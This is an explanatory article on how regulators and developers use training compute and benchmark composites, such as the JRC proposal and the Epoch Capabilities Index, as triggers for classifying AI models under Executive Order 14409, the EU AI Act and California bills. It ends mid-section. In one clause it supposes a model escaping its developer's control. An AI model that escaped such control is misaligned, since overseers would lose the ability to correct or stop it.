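# Benchmark scores as triggers for classifying AI systems by capability and risk

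## What a proxy trigger is and which rules use one

Governments and AI companies sort AI systems into classes that determine whether a developer must report to an authority, test for dangerous abilities, protect the model against theft, or hold back a release. The people who write these rules usually care about how capable or dangerous a system is, but they can't measure either directly. So they use a proxy trigger, which is something they can measure, such as the amount of computation used in training or the score on a set of tests, with a set value above which the stricter class begins.

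### Executive Order 14409

The United States adopted a benchmark trigger on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of the order concerns the defence of computer systems. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, an intelligence agency within the defence department) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify a test or a score, or define the class in any other way. It also covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is poor at attacking software would not be covered.

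The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. It is less clear whether the Director sets the threshold, classifies individual models, or does both. The sentence that assigns "such a determination" to the Director comes directly after the words about the threshold, which suggests that the Director sets it. A later paragraph has developers engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model falls in the class. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads the order as giving the Director both jobs and objects that nobody outside could then catch an error. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, also expects the Director to make the final decision on each model.

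Formally, developers of covered models are invited to cooperate with the government but are not required to. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and may work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the later public release, as news reports often describe. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

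The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. In September the standards were still unknown, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say his company had submitted its Astra model.

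No public text is known as of early December 2026, and attempts to obtain it have failed so far. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks, almost entirely blacked out, as screenshots in Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, show. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release the rest (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The accompanying index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) on the small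 news site Bot Mutiny.

The index lists 28 messages to AI laboratories, dated 25 June to 17 September, that name the partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The oldest predates the framework document by five weeks. Unless the index uses "covered" loosely, officials were treating at least one model as covered before the framework was complete. It is not known which model that was, or on what score it was covered. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

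Conner had argued in August that the scheme is voluntary in name only. His advocacy piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), cites two episodes. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited for official approval in July before launching the model broadly. If Conner is right about the pressure on developers, the class matters far more than its text suggests. But both episodes came before the framework was final, so they are little evidence of how the benchmark trigger itself works.

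Outside evidence about the government's testing has also become scarcer. The Commerce Department's small centre for AI testing has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A separate White House accord, which six companies have signed, works without a trigger of any kind: 

its commitments, such as an external auditor by 31 December 2026, apply to whoever signed, whatever their models can do, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

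### The terms, and two ways to be wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. A cyber benchmark might contain 100 programs with known flaws, and a model's score would be the number it exploits. A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of one they can't measure directly. A trigger is a rule that places a system in a class with attached duties when a proxy passes a certain value, called the cut-off.

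Capability means what a system can do when a competent user has suitable tools to use with it. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and it depends on many things outside the system, including who has access, what safeguards the developer runs, and how well the possible victims have protected themselves. The same model can therefore pose different risks with different users, even though its capability stays the same.

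A system enters the class when its proxy value *x* is at or above the cut-off *c*. The target *t* is the quantity that the rule-makers care about, and *t\** is the level of it at which they want the class to begin. A false negative is a system that belongs in the class but is left out (*t* ≥ *t\** but *x* < *c*). A false positive is a system that is included but does not belong (*x* ≥ *c* but *t* < *t\**).

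In a hypothetical set of 40 models, 10 have the cyber capability the class should capture. A cut-off score of 70% catches 8 of those 10 and 3 of the other 30, so it misses 20% of the models that belong in the class and wrongly includes 10% of those that do not. Lowering the cut-off to 60% might catch 9 of the 10 but also 7 of the other 30. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires better information.

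How much weight each error should get depends on the duties. Under the executive order, a false negative could let a model able to break into hospital networks be released before anyone has patched them, while a false positive takes up some weeks of officials' time and perhaps delays the release. Where the duties are compulsory and expensive, false positives do more harm, especially to small developers. Counting either error also requires an independent measure of *t*. Nobody outside the government can count the errors for Executive Order 14409, because the benchmark is classified and there is no published list of covered models.

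### Four inferences

Between a number and a legal duty lie four inferences, and a trigger needs all of them.

1. The score reflects the capability. A model that exploits 80 of 100 test programs should be better at attacking real software than one that exploits 40, and the difference should not come from memorised answers or a more generous test set-up.
2. The capability enables harm. Finding flaws in software has to be a step that attackers actually need help with. If stolen passwords already get them in, a better flaw-finder changes less.
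3. The harm is likely enough to matter. Someone must have access to the model, a reason to misuse it and a target that cannot defend itself in time; or the system must be prone to cause the harm on its own.
4. The duty fits the class. What the rule demands of systems above the cut-off has to reduce the harm in question.

The executive order does reasonably well on the last of these, at least in design. It combines early access with a clearinghouse that coordinates how vulnerabilities are found and patches distributed. If the danger is that a new model finds thousands of old flaws, letting defenders use it first is a sensible remedy. The same 30 days would do little if the danger were that the model might escape its developer's control.

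Evidence for one inference does not support the next. A developer could show that a benchmark predicts real hacking ability almost perfectly, but that would not show how much harm follows. Rules can also settle an inference by definition. Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with significant effects on the EU market. The general route into the class therefore depends on capability alone. A legislature may well choose this because capability is easier to assess than risk, but the definition is not evidence that the models in the class are the ones that endanger people.

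### Compute, scores and capability thresholds

Existing triggers differ in what someone has to measure, at what moment, and who does it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the usual kind of language model, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers choose both inputs, so they can estimate training compute before the training run starts, which they can't do for any other trigger.

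The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26, as do New York and Illinois. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with large revenues. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute falls between the European and American thresholds. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them need about 29 days to reach 10^25 and ten times as long to reach 10^26.

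Compute measures an input to training. A regulator can use it to decide which companies to watch, but two models trained with equal compute may differ a good deal in what they can do, because data and training methods differ. A benchmark score is closer to capability because it records performance, but the test can't be run until the model exists, and the result depends on the test conditions. Executive Order 14409 is unusual in using a benchmarking process as the trigger itself.

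Developers set capability thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that describes, in words, abilities that would call for stronger protection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating them from end to end against reasonably hardened targets. No single score corresponds to this description, so the company makes a judgement after staff review benchmark results, expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and trials with users. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold, because it could not rule that out.

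| Trigger | What someone measures | When | Who measures | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations in training | Estimate before training, total at the end | The developer | EU AI Act (10^25 FLOP); California, New York, Illinois (10^26) |
| Benchmark score | Performance on fixed tasks | Once a model exists, and again after changes | A developer, contractor or agency | Executive Order 14409 |
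| Capability threshold | Whether a model can do what a written description specifies | During development and before release | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |

A law can also use different kinds of trigger in sequence. California's law uses compute to identify frontier models, then requires large developers to publish a framework that sets out their own thresholds for dangerous capability. The developer is therefore responsible for the closer examination.

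### California's abandoned benchmark clause

California came close to putting benchmark scores into law two years before the executive order. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on benchmarks commonly used for the most advanced systems. It also included models that fell short on a specific benchmark but had similar general capability. The drafters added these criteria because training methods improve, so a later model can match a 2024 frontier model with much less compute, and a compute threshold alone would miss it.

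An intermediate version of the bill tied the clause more closely to compute. Amendments in June 2024 then replaced it with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, in addition to the 10^26-operation threshold. The bill texts don't include reasons for the amendments, but the debate around them suggests one. Critics had objected that the performance of a 2024 frontier model would soon be cheap to reach, and that the bill would then cover start-ups and university groups. Wiener presented the cost floor as an assurance to those developers.

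The bill was also hard to apply. It imposed duties before training, when a model has no score. It listed no benchmarks and did not say how close scores had to be to count as "similar", so two careful developers could have reached opposite conclusions about the same system.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. The deleted clause would have met part of that objection. But a fixed performance line creates a dilemma for anyone drafting a benchmark trigger, because it catches cheap systems that can do what the expensive ones did, and so the class it defines keeps growing.

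### What the EU AI Act demands of a proxy

The European legislature instead made the threshold relative. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ...". The Center for American Progress describes covered frontier models in almost the same words, though the executive order contains no such description. Under a relative definition, the threshold rises whenever the best models improve, so a model that qualified two years ago may no longer match the most advanced ones, even though it can still do everything it could do then.

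Article 51 uses the definition to classify models. A general-purpose model belongs to the class "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are to establish with appropriate technical tools and methodologies, "including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission can also designate a model on further criteria. Under the second paragraph, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A provider whose model has such capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Providers of models in the class have extra duties, including adversarial testing, the reduction of systemic risks, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Under the third paragraph, the Commission must amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when technical progress makes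 that necessary.

Compute is thus a proxy for capability, which is the scheme's actual criterion. Recital 111, part of the explanatory preamble, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do. It adds that any thresholds, tools and benchmarks that supplement or replace compute should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Recitals are not binding in the way that articles are, but they guide interpretation. This standard covers both capability and systemic risk, and a measure can predict the first well but the second badly. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has worked on a composite benchmark score, which mainly addresses capability.

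The recital gives no figure for "strong", and even a strongly correlated proxy can misclassify models near the line. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true capability, which most researchers would call very good, and both are normally distributed, the true values scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44 of the spread between models. Of the models whose predicted capability is 0.44 of a standard deviation below the line, about 16% are actually above it. Models predicted to be exactly on the line are equally likely to be above or below it.

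## Whether one score can stand for capability

Recital 111 calls for strong predictors of capability but names only compute. The most explicit candidate so far is in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. The study combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and sets the cut-off at the number a chosen reference model obtains.

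The authors are outside experts, and their proposal is not Commission policy. The JRC published the study in October 2025 in a collection of external reports on the AI Act, with a notice that the opinions are the authors' own. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their worked example a proof of concept with many known failures. They also leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51, a question outside the scope of their report.

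### How the JRC composite works

The proposed basket has six benchmarks, but the worked example uses only four, which the authors ran on 33 models. MMLU-Pro has academic multiple-choice questions with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises from 2021. The example leaves out the only two benchmarks in the basket that test agents, meaning systems that work through a task in many steps with software tools. These are subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench.

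The calculation begins by standardising the scores. For each benchmark, the authors subtract the mean score *m* of the 33 models and divide by the standard deviation *s*, so that a result of +1 means one standard deviation better than the average model. Principal component analysis then finds the weights *w* (with squares that add up to 1) for which the weighted sum of the standardised scores varies most from model to model:

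PC1 = Σ *w* × (*x* − *m*) / *s*

This sum is the first principal component, PC1. Once the authority has fixed *m*, *s* and *w*, they collapse into one coefficient per benchmark and a constant, and a developer can work out the result on a pocket calculator:

Score = 2.60*P* + 3.27*G* + 2.30*L* + 1.98*H* − 5.25

Here *P* is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, *G* its score on GPQA-diamond, *L* on MATH-level-5 and *H* on HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1.

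For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the sum looks like this:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o's score | Coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 2.60 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 3.27 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 |
| Total | | | 0.98 |

GPT-4o's total is 0.993 with unrounded coefficients. An average model in the table would score 0, and the composite's standard deviation is about 1.7, so GPT-4o is roughly 0.6 standard deviations above the average.

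The four tests have almost equal weights in standardised units, so the larger coefficient on GPQA-diamond does not mean that the method treats it as the most informative test. A point on GPQA-diamond counts for more because the models' scores on it were closer together, with a standard deviation of about 15 points against about 23 on HumanEval. Much of the spread on HumanEval comes from four models that scored below 23%, including DeepSeek-R1, which kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Without those four models, the standard deviation on HumanEval drops to about 10 points, and each point would count more than twice as much if the standardised weight stayed the same. The weight of a point therefore depends partly on a faulty test run and on weak models that nobody would consider for the class.

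The regulator also has to set the cut-off, by picking a model that it regards as just capable enough and using that model's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o, but described the choice as arbitrary and said that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. With GPT-4o as the reference, 9 of the 33 models reach the cut-off, compared with only 2 for o1-preview, an early version of o1. So somebody must decide which models count as "the most advanced" before the composite can extend that decision to other models.

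The paper also offers a simpler version, which puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the results, using equal weights or weights set by the authority. With equal weights, GPT-4o scores 0.638, and the same nine models reach that score. If a regulator wanted a composite at all, this version would be easier to explain to a company or a judge, and the example gives little reason to prefer the more complex one.

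### The early exits

Testing every small model on every benchmark would waste money, so the study proposes a tiered procedure with illustrative percentages:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. Models that get this far take the rest of the basket, including the expensive agentic tests, and receive a composite score.

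These exits save effort, but they also change the rule. A hypothetical model that scored 64% on MMLU-Pro, 70% on GPQA-diamond, 90% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval would have a composite of 2.65, higher than that of OpenAI's o1-mini, the third-ranked model in the table. Under the tiered procedure, the model would exit after the first test, so nobody would calculate its composite.

The wording of the middle step is also ambiguous. A model exits the process at this step if it scores "lower than 40% and 45% respectively", which could mean falling short on either test or on both. Claude 3 Opus, with 44.4% on GPQA-diamond and 37.7% on MATH-level-5, would exit under the first reading and continue under the second. None of the nine models above the GPT-4o line would exit early under either reading, so the ambiguity does no harm in the example, but it would matter for a model with very uneven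 abilities.

### The argument for a composite

The proposal is based on the premises that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, that the common factor behind their scores is general capability, and that a cut-off on this factor picks out the most capable models. Someone could accept the first premise and still doubt the other two, since a correlation between tests does not establish what causes it, and a factor that describes models well on average may describe an individual model poorly.

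Scores on different benchmarks are known to correlate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 across categories.

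Hobbhahn and colleagues took their method from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). An ordinary scaling law relates models' compute to their errors, and researchers usually have to fit a separate one for each model family. Ruan and colleagues looked for a relation that would hold across families. They hypothesized that families differ in how efficiently they convert compute into a few underlying abilities, and that these abilities determine performance on more complex tasks. They extracted the abilities from existing benchmark results, so they did not need to train a series of models.

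According to the JRC study, three components together accounted for 97% of the variation in scores in that work, and the resulting measure rose roughly with the logarithm of compute. This is good evidence that a few numbers can summarise many benchmarks. But the JRC composite keeps only one of the three components, so the 97% figure does not apply to it.

Studies that borrow factor analysis from psychology have produced similar results. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain the pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found the same pattern among 591 models on 12 tests, with a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They also found a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. Burnell,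 Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied only 29 models and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) described the results better than one. The models in both studies predate the reasoning models that now lead most benchmarks.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a newer analysis of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in scores. Every benchmark's correlation with that factor (its loading) was above 0.76. The paper presents this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, since ten tests that measure the same thing leave other abilities untested.

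### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The JRC method needs a score for every model on every benchmark. Real data have large gaps, because developers stop running old tests and don't run new ones on old models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a composite score that works despite these gaps.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind it. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. Their model gives every AI system a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predicts:

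score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

If a system's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The curve flattens towards 100% far above that point and towards 0% far below it, reflecting how little very easy and very hard tests distinguish between systems. The slope determines how quickly the curve rises in between. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that bring the predictions closest to the observed scores.

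GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had an estimated capability of 2.65, and GPT-4o had 1.77. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 79% for GPT-5 and 22% for GPT-4o. Two systems that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as results from other systems link the tests they did take.

The published index has since grown to 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*), and a Bayesian version of the model now gives margins of uncertainty (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some of its researchers helped write it, but the index belongs to Epoch alone.

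Ho and colleagues also checked their capability estimates against a separate measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line on about 60% of the systems and tested it on the others. The estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. This supports the composite better than correlations among its component benchmarks do, because the time horizon is based on longer practical tasks. It is also a reason to prefer a composite to any single benchmark if only one number can be used.

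### How much the common factor leaves out

In the JRC data, PC1 explained 69% of the variance, and the next two components explained 18% and 6%. The baseline for the 69% is about 25%, because each component would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. Since PC1 weights the benchmarks nearly equally, its 69% share corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between them, which is substantial but well below what interchangeable benchmarks would show.

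The models' spread along the second component is about half their spread along PC1 (the square root of 18/69 is 0.51), so two models with identical composites can differ noticeably in what they are good at.

The size of the first factor varies a good deal between studies, partly because they use different numbers of benchmarks and partly because they sample different models. Two of the analyses in the table come from Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and one from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

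| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first factor | Share if the benchmarks were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and colleagues | 33 | 4 | 69% | 25% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 8% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | 10% |
| Krakauer, 2023 to early 2025 | 19 | 5 | 90% | 20% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 only | 4 | 4 | 64% | 33% (four models allow only three components) |
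| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 onwards | About half | Under 6% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, since some of the studies use factor analysis and others principal components. But in every study, the first factor's share of the variance is well above its baseline and below 100%.

Krakauer's work bears most directly on whether reasoning models have changed the structure. He grouped his models by period and ran the analysis on four older benchmarks within each group. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following half-year, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 appeared. He interprets the decline as a general factor splitting up as models specialise.

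Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to support that conclusion. When he added the models one at a time to a growing sample, the share for the same four benchmarks stayed above 90%. The analysis of 156 models also found a single factor, but a sample that broad could hide a split among the strongest models. It is still unclear whether the common factor is weakening at the frontier, and the answer matters for any trigger meant to identify frontier models.

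Krakauer also found that after he removed the first component, the average correlation between the remainders was −0.24. He took this as a sign of specialisation underneath the general factor. But when five benchmarks load about equally on the first component, their remainders must roughly cancel out, so the average correlation between them has to be close to −1/4 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval at 0.53. This suggests two families of skill, one for difficult reasoning and another for carrying out routine steps.

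Epoch's analysis of the remainder covers many more benchmarks, including agentic ones. It found a second component, after the general one, that was borderline significant when compared with random data. Benchmarks of office work and computer use had large positive weights on this component, while tests of vision and the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had negative weights. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The five with the lowest values all came from OpenAI, and GPT-5 had the lowest of all. The details are uncertain because Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from the most similar models. But the pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents, and the neat split by developer makes it hard to dismiss as noise.

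### What the common factor measures

A strong common factor is not necessarily a single ability. In a 1916 reply to Spearman, Godfrey Thomson pointed out that test scores will correlate if the tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. It is impossible to tell from the correlations alone whether this or one general ability explains them. AI models' scores could also correlate for several other reasons.

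In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. He fitted an alternative statistical model in which size affects several abilities, those abilities affect the scores, and the scores contain measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, it predicted scores on held-out tests more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' approach, and the dominant factor disappeared.

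If Kearns is right, a composite trigger partly duplicates the compute trigger it is meant to improve on. The composite still has some use, because larger models tend to be more capable and a score can separate models of equal compute. But when two models of similar size behave differently, a regulator would want to know about the abilities that Kearns separates from scale.

A common factor could also arise because newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer tested this by removing each benchmark's trend over time from the scores of his 19 models. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. Models that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others too, so release dates alone don't explain the common factor.

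Epoch's analysis frames the remaining disagreement as a choice between a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the contingent world, abilities are independent and developers must work on each separately, but they improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch sees weak evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's Claude models, which did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics despite the company's extra work on agentic coding.

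For a trigger, the difference matters in two situations. The first is when a regulator uses the composite to judge skills that nobody tested, such as planning a cyberattack. A high composite is much stronger evidence about those skills if abilities are deep than if they are contingent. The second is when a developer deliberately builds a system for one purpose. Such a system could depart from the usual pattern only if abilities are contingent, and the composite would then describe it badly. A regulator that only ranks ordinary general-purpose models on the kinds of task in the basket does not need to know whether abilities are deep or contingent.

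The choice of benchmarks limits what the factor can represent. Epoch AI found almost no cybersecurity tests in the pool for its general index and had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index (*Domain-specific ECI*). The general index would therefore be an odd choice for a cyber trigger like the one in Executive Order 14409. A high general score might well go along with skill at attacking software, but showing that would require cyber tests.

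The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a different objection, that distances on scales such as the ECI depend on modelling assumptions. Ten points at one end need not represent as much progress as ten points at the other. This is a serious problem for measuring the speed of AI progress, but less of one for a trigger, which only has to establish whether a model is above or below a threshold. The essay also objects that a tendency to get high scores is related to capability but is not the same thing, and this objection applies fully to triggers.

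### Models near the cut-off

A trigger has to sort models close to the threshold, and benchmark scores are less correlated among those models than studies usually report. Models as far apart as o3-mini and Llama 2 can be told apart without a composite score.

The reason is that strong correlations depend on a wide spread of models. If one model is far better than another, almost any test will put them in the same order. When the two are close, the peculiarities of each test matter more. Statisticians have a formula for this effect. If two tests correlate at *r* among all models, and a subgroup has a spread on one of the tests that is only a fraction *u* of the full spread, the correlation within the subgroup is:

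*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, a correlation of 0.73 falls to 0.47 in a subgroup with half the spread, and to 0.26 in one with a quarter of the spread. Epoch AI similarly warns of its own correlations that results ranging from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 will agree with almost any other benchmark, while tests that cover only recent models might rank some of them differently.

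The JRC table shows the effect, though on few models. The average correlation between benchmarks is about 0.59 for all 33 models but about 0.42 for the ten ranked fifth to fourteenth, a group that includes GPT-4o in ninth place. The correlation between MMLU-Pro and MATH-level-5 falls from 0.59 to 0.25. Some of this decline is built in, because models with similar totals that score lower on one test must score higher on another, but these are the models a regulator would have to tell apart.

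The correlation between two benchmarks can vary widely with the sample of models. MMLU-Pro and HumanEval correlate at about 0.72 in the JRC table, where a handful of very weak models widen the range of scores. In Krakauer's collection, where few models had both scores, the correlation was 0.04.

Fit statistics have the same weakness as correlations, since they describe all the models together. Ho and colleagues report that their single capability number predicts scores with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 0.81 on those with more than 40. If the scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.81 means a typical error of about 9 points, and 0.71 means about 11. Some models will have larger errors, and a high average R² doesn't limit how large those errors can be.

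The errors are also not random. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability number predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models beat the prediction and several Claude models fell short. Random errors would tend to cancel out over a company's successive releases, but errors that follow a developer's priorities will recur in each new model. The share of coding or vision tests in a composite would therefore affect which company's models are more likely to stay out of the class.

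Small differences in score can decide how a model near the cut-off is classified. Mistral Large scored 0.942 in the JRC table, below the cut-off of 0.993. It would have reached the cut-off with a gain of 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or about three more correct answers out of 198. A difference of three questions is no evidence that GPT-4o has high-impact capabilities and Mistral Large does not. Any cut-off produces near misses like this one, including those not based on composite scores.

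### Strengths that offset weaknesses

A weighted sum lets good results in one area offset poor results in another, at a rate set by the coefficients. Under the JRC formula, 20 more points on GPQA-diamond add 0.654 to the composite. That offsets a loss of 28 points on MATH-level-5 (0.654 / 2.30 = 0.284), 25 on MMLU-Pro, or 33 on HumanEval.

Suppose a developer changed GPT-4o in this way, so that it scored 63.9% on GPQA-diamond and 19.2% on MATH-level-5. Only two of the 33 models would score higher on the science questions, and only three would score lower on the mathematics. The composite would still be 0.993, exactly on the line. Under the tiered procedure, the model might never receive a composite, because the middle step is ambiguous. The model would leave the procedure early if one low score is enough, but would continue if a model must fail both tests.

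Abilities mostly tend to rise together among mainstream models, so defenders of the composite can reply that such lopsided models hardly exist. The trade-offs in the JRC data are milder. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Opus have almost the same composite, 0.523 and 0.493. Claude scored 8.5 points higher on GPQA-diamond, while Llama scored 7.5 points higher on MATH-level-5 and slightly higher on the other two tests. Treating these models as equals seems reasonable for most purposes. The defenders' reply is much weaker for a system built for a single purpose, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable within their domain.

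Whether high scores should be able to offset low ones depends on what the class is for. If legislators want to capture models that are broadly useful, an average is a sensible summary. If they worry about a harm that requires several skills in sequence, the weakest skill may limit an attacker, and a high score elsewhere should not make up for it. If a single skill is enough to cause the harm, the average understates the danger from any model that has that skill and little else. A rule could deal with the last two cases by setting separate conditions for separate abilities, but this would require more testing and create more cut-offs to argue about.

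The AI Act does not settle whether one score can stand for capability. Its definition uses the plural "capabilities", so a provider could argue that a model far behind in mathematics does not match the most advanced models. The Commission could answer that matching them in science and programming is enough, or that only the overall level counts. The JRC composite adds up the scores, which assumes without argument that only the overall level counts.

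## Systems that a single measure misplaces

A composite score is accurate only if each score in it reflects what the model can do. Several scores in the JRC's table of 33 models clearly don't, and the worst of them put one of the strongest models of early 2025 near the bottom.

### Faulty scores in the JRC table

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, came 31st out of 33 with a composite of −2.658. This put it below Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, which scored −1.752. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that R1 scored so low because it kept running out of tokens. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. If the tester allows too few tokens, the text breaks off before the answer, and the scoring program counts the question as wrong.

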